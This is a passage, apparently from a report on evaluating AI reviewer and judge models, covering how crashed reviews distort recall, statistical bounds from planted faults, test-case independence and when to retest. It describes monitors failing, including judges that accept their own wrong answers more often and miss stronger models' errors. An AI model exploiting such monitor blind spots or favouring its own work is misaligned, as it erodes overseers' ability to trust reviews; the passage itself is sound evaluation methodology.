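In the earlier pilot, the reviewer made at least one important finding on 8 of 20 tasks (95% confidence interval 19.1% to 63.9%). A single Claude model decided which findings were important. The result doesn't measure recall, because nobody independently established which answers contained errors. It also doesn't show whether review improved the work, because no one acted on the findings.

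Counting failed reviews as approvals makes a reviewer seem to catch fewer wrong outputs, and reject fewer correct ones, than it does when it works. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones when it completes a review, but one review in ten crashes. If the crashes count as approvals, its measured recall falls to 81% and its false-rejection rate to 9%.

Failed review calls can also distort comparisons. Fourteen of Song's review calls failed, and the original scoring treated them as reviews with no findings. Eight of the 14 came from one setup, where a small model reviewed the work without seeing the original request. Withholding the request seemed to raise that model's score by 3.0 points when Song excluded the failed calls, but by only 0.9 when they counted as empty reviews.

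The team should report the reviewer's accuracy on valid reviews and, separately, what the whole pipeline did with every output. If the pipeline releases a wrong output after the reviewer crashes, that counts as a false acceptance. Before the main test, the team can check that the pipeline doesn't treat a cut-off input, a reviewer stopped midway or an empty response as approval.

### How many faults are enough?

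If a reviewer's true recall is *R*, it catches all of *n* independent faults with probability *R*ⁿ. When it catches all *n*, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its recall is the value of *R* at which this probability is 5%, which is 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Faults tested, all caught | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% |
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 59 | 95.0% |
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 299 | 99.0% |

A reviewer that catches all 20 faults could therefore still have a true miss rate of almost one in seven. If those 20 faults are spread evenly over four stages, the lower bound on the catch rate for each stage is only 54.9%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 faults if the reviewer catches them all, or 473 if it misses one.

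These bounds assume that the faults are a random sample of the kind the team cares about, that the labels are right, and that each fault is an independent trial. They also assume that the team chose the number of faults in advance and didn't adjust the reviewer to catch these particular ones. Catching 299 planted faults doesn't establish how reliably the reviewer catches natural ones. If 10% of the pipeline's outputs fail, the team needs about 3,000 outputs to collect 299 natural failures.

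A team can easily break the requirement for separate trials by reusing the same test sentences. Mohammadi planted 50 false promises in the agent's replies but used only four different sentences. The step-checking judge caught one sentence all 8 times it appeared, but caught only 1 of the 42 cases that used the other three. The result depends mostly on which four sentences the test included, so the 50 cases give much less information than 50 separate trials would.

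The test set also needs many correct outputs, because most real outputs may be correct. The same judge rejected none of 100 correct runs, but its false-rejection rate could still be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval). If 5% of real runs were faulty, up to 45% of its rejections could be wrong.

Comparing two versions of the pipeline takes even more work. Necula's two retry methods gave different outcomes in 24 of 90 paired runs, and each method did better in 12 of them. At that rate of disagreement, a team would need more than 800 independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points. A small team may only be able to detect large effects.

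### When to repeat the test

A new producer can make an unchanged reviewer less effective. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers and found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect. An upgraded producer may therefore make fewer errors, but the reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

A reviewer's error rate also depends on whether the same model produced the work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same fixed set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

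Harder tasks can raise the false-rejection rate. Zhou and colleagues found that models were less likely to recognise correct answers to difficult problems. Rejections are also less likely to be right when fewer runs are faulty. For the strongest judge in Ghafouri's study, 63% of warnings would be right if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were.

Even an update to the software that runs the reviewer is a reason to repeat the test. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model but a newer version of that software, the number of correct runs it flagged fell from 33 to 23 in 100. A team that has changed its reviewer's instructions after studying the missed faults also needs new faults for the next test, because a reviewer that now catches the old ones may still miss others.
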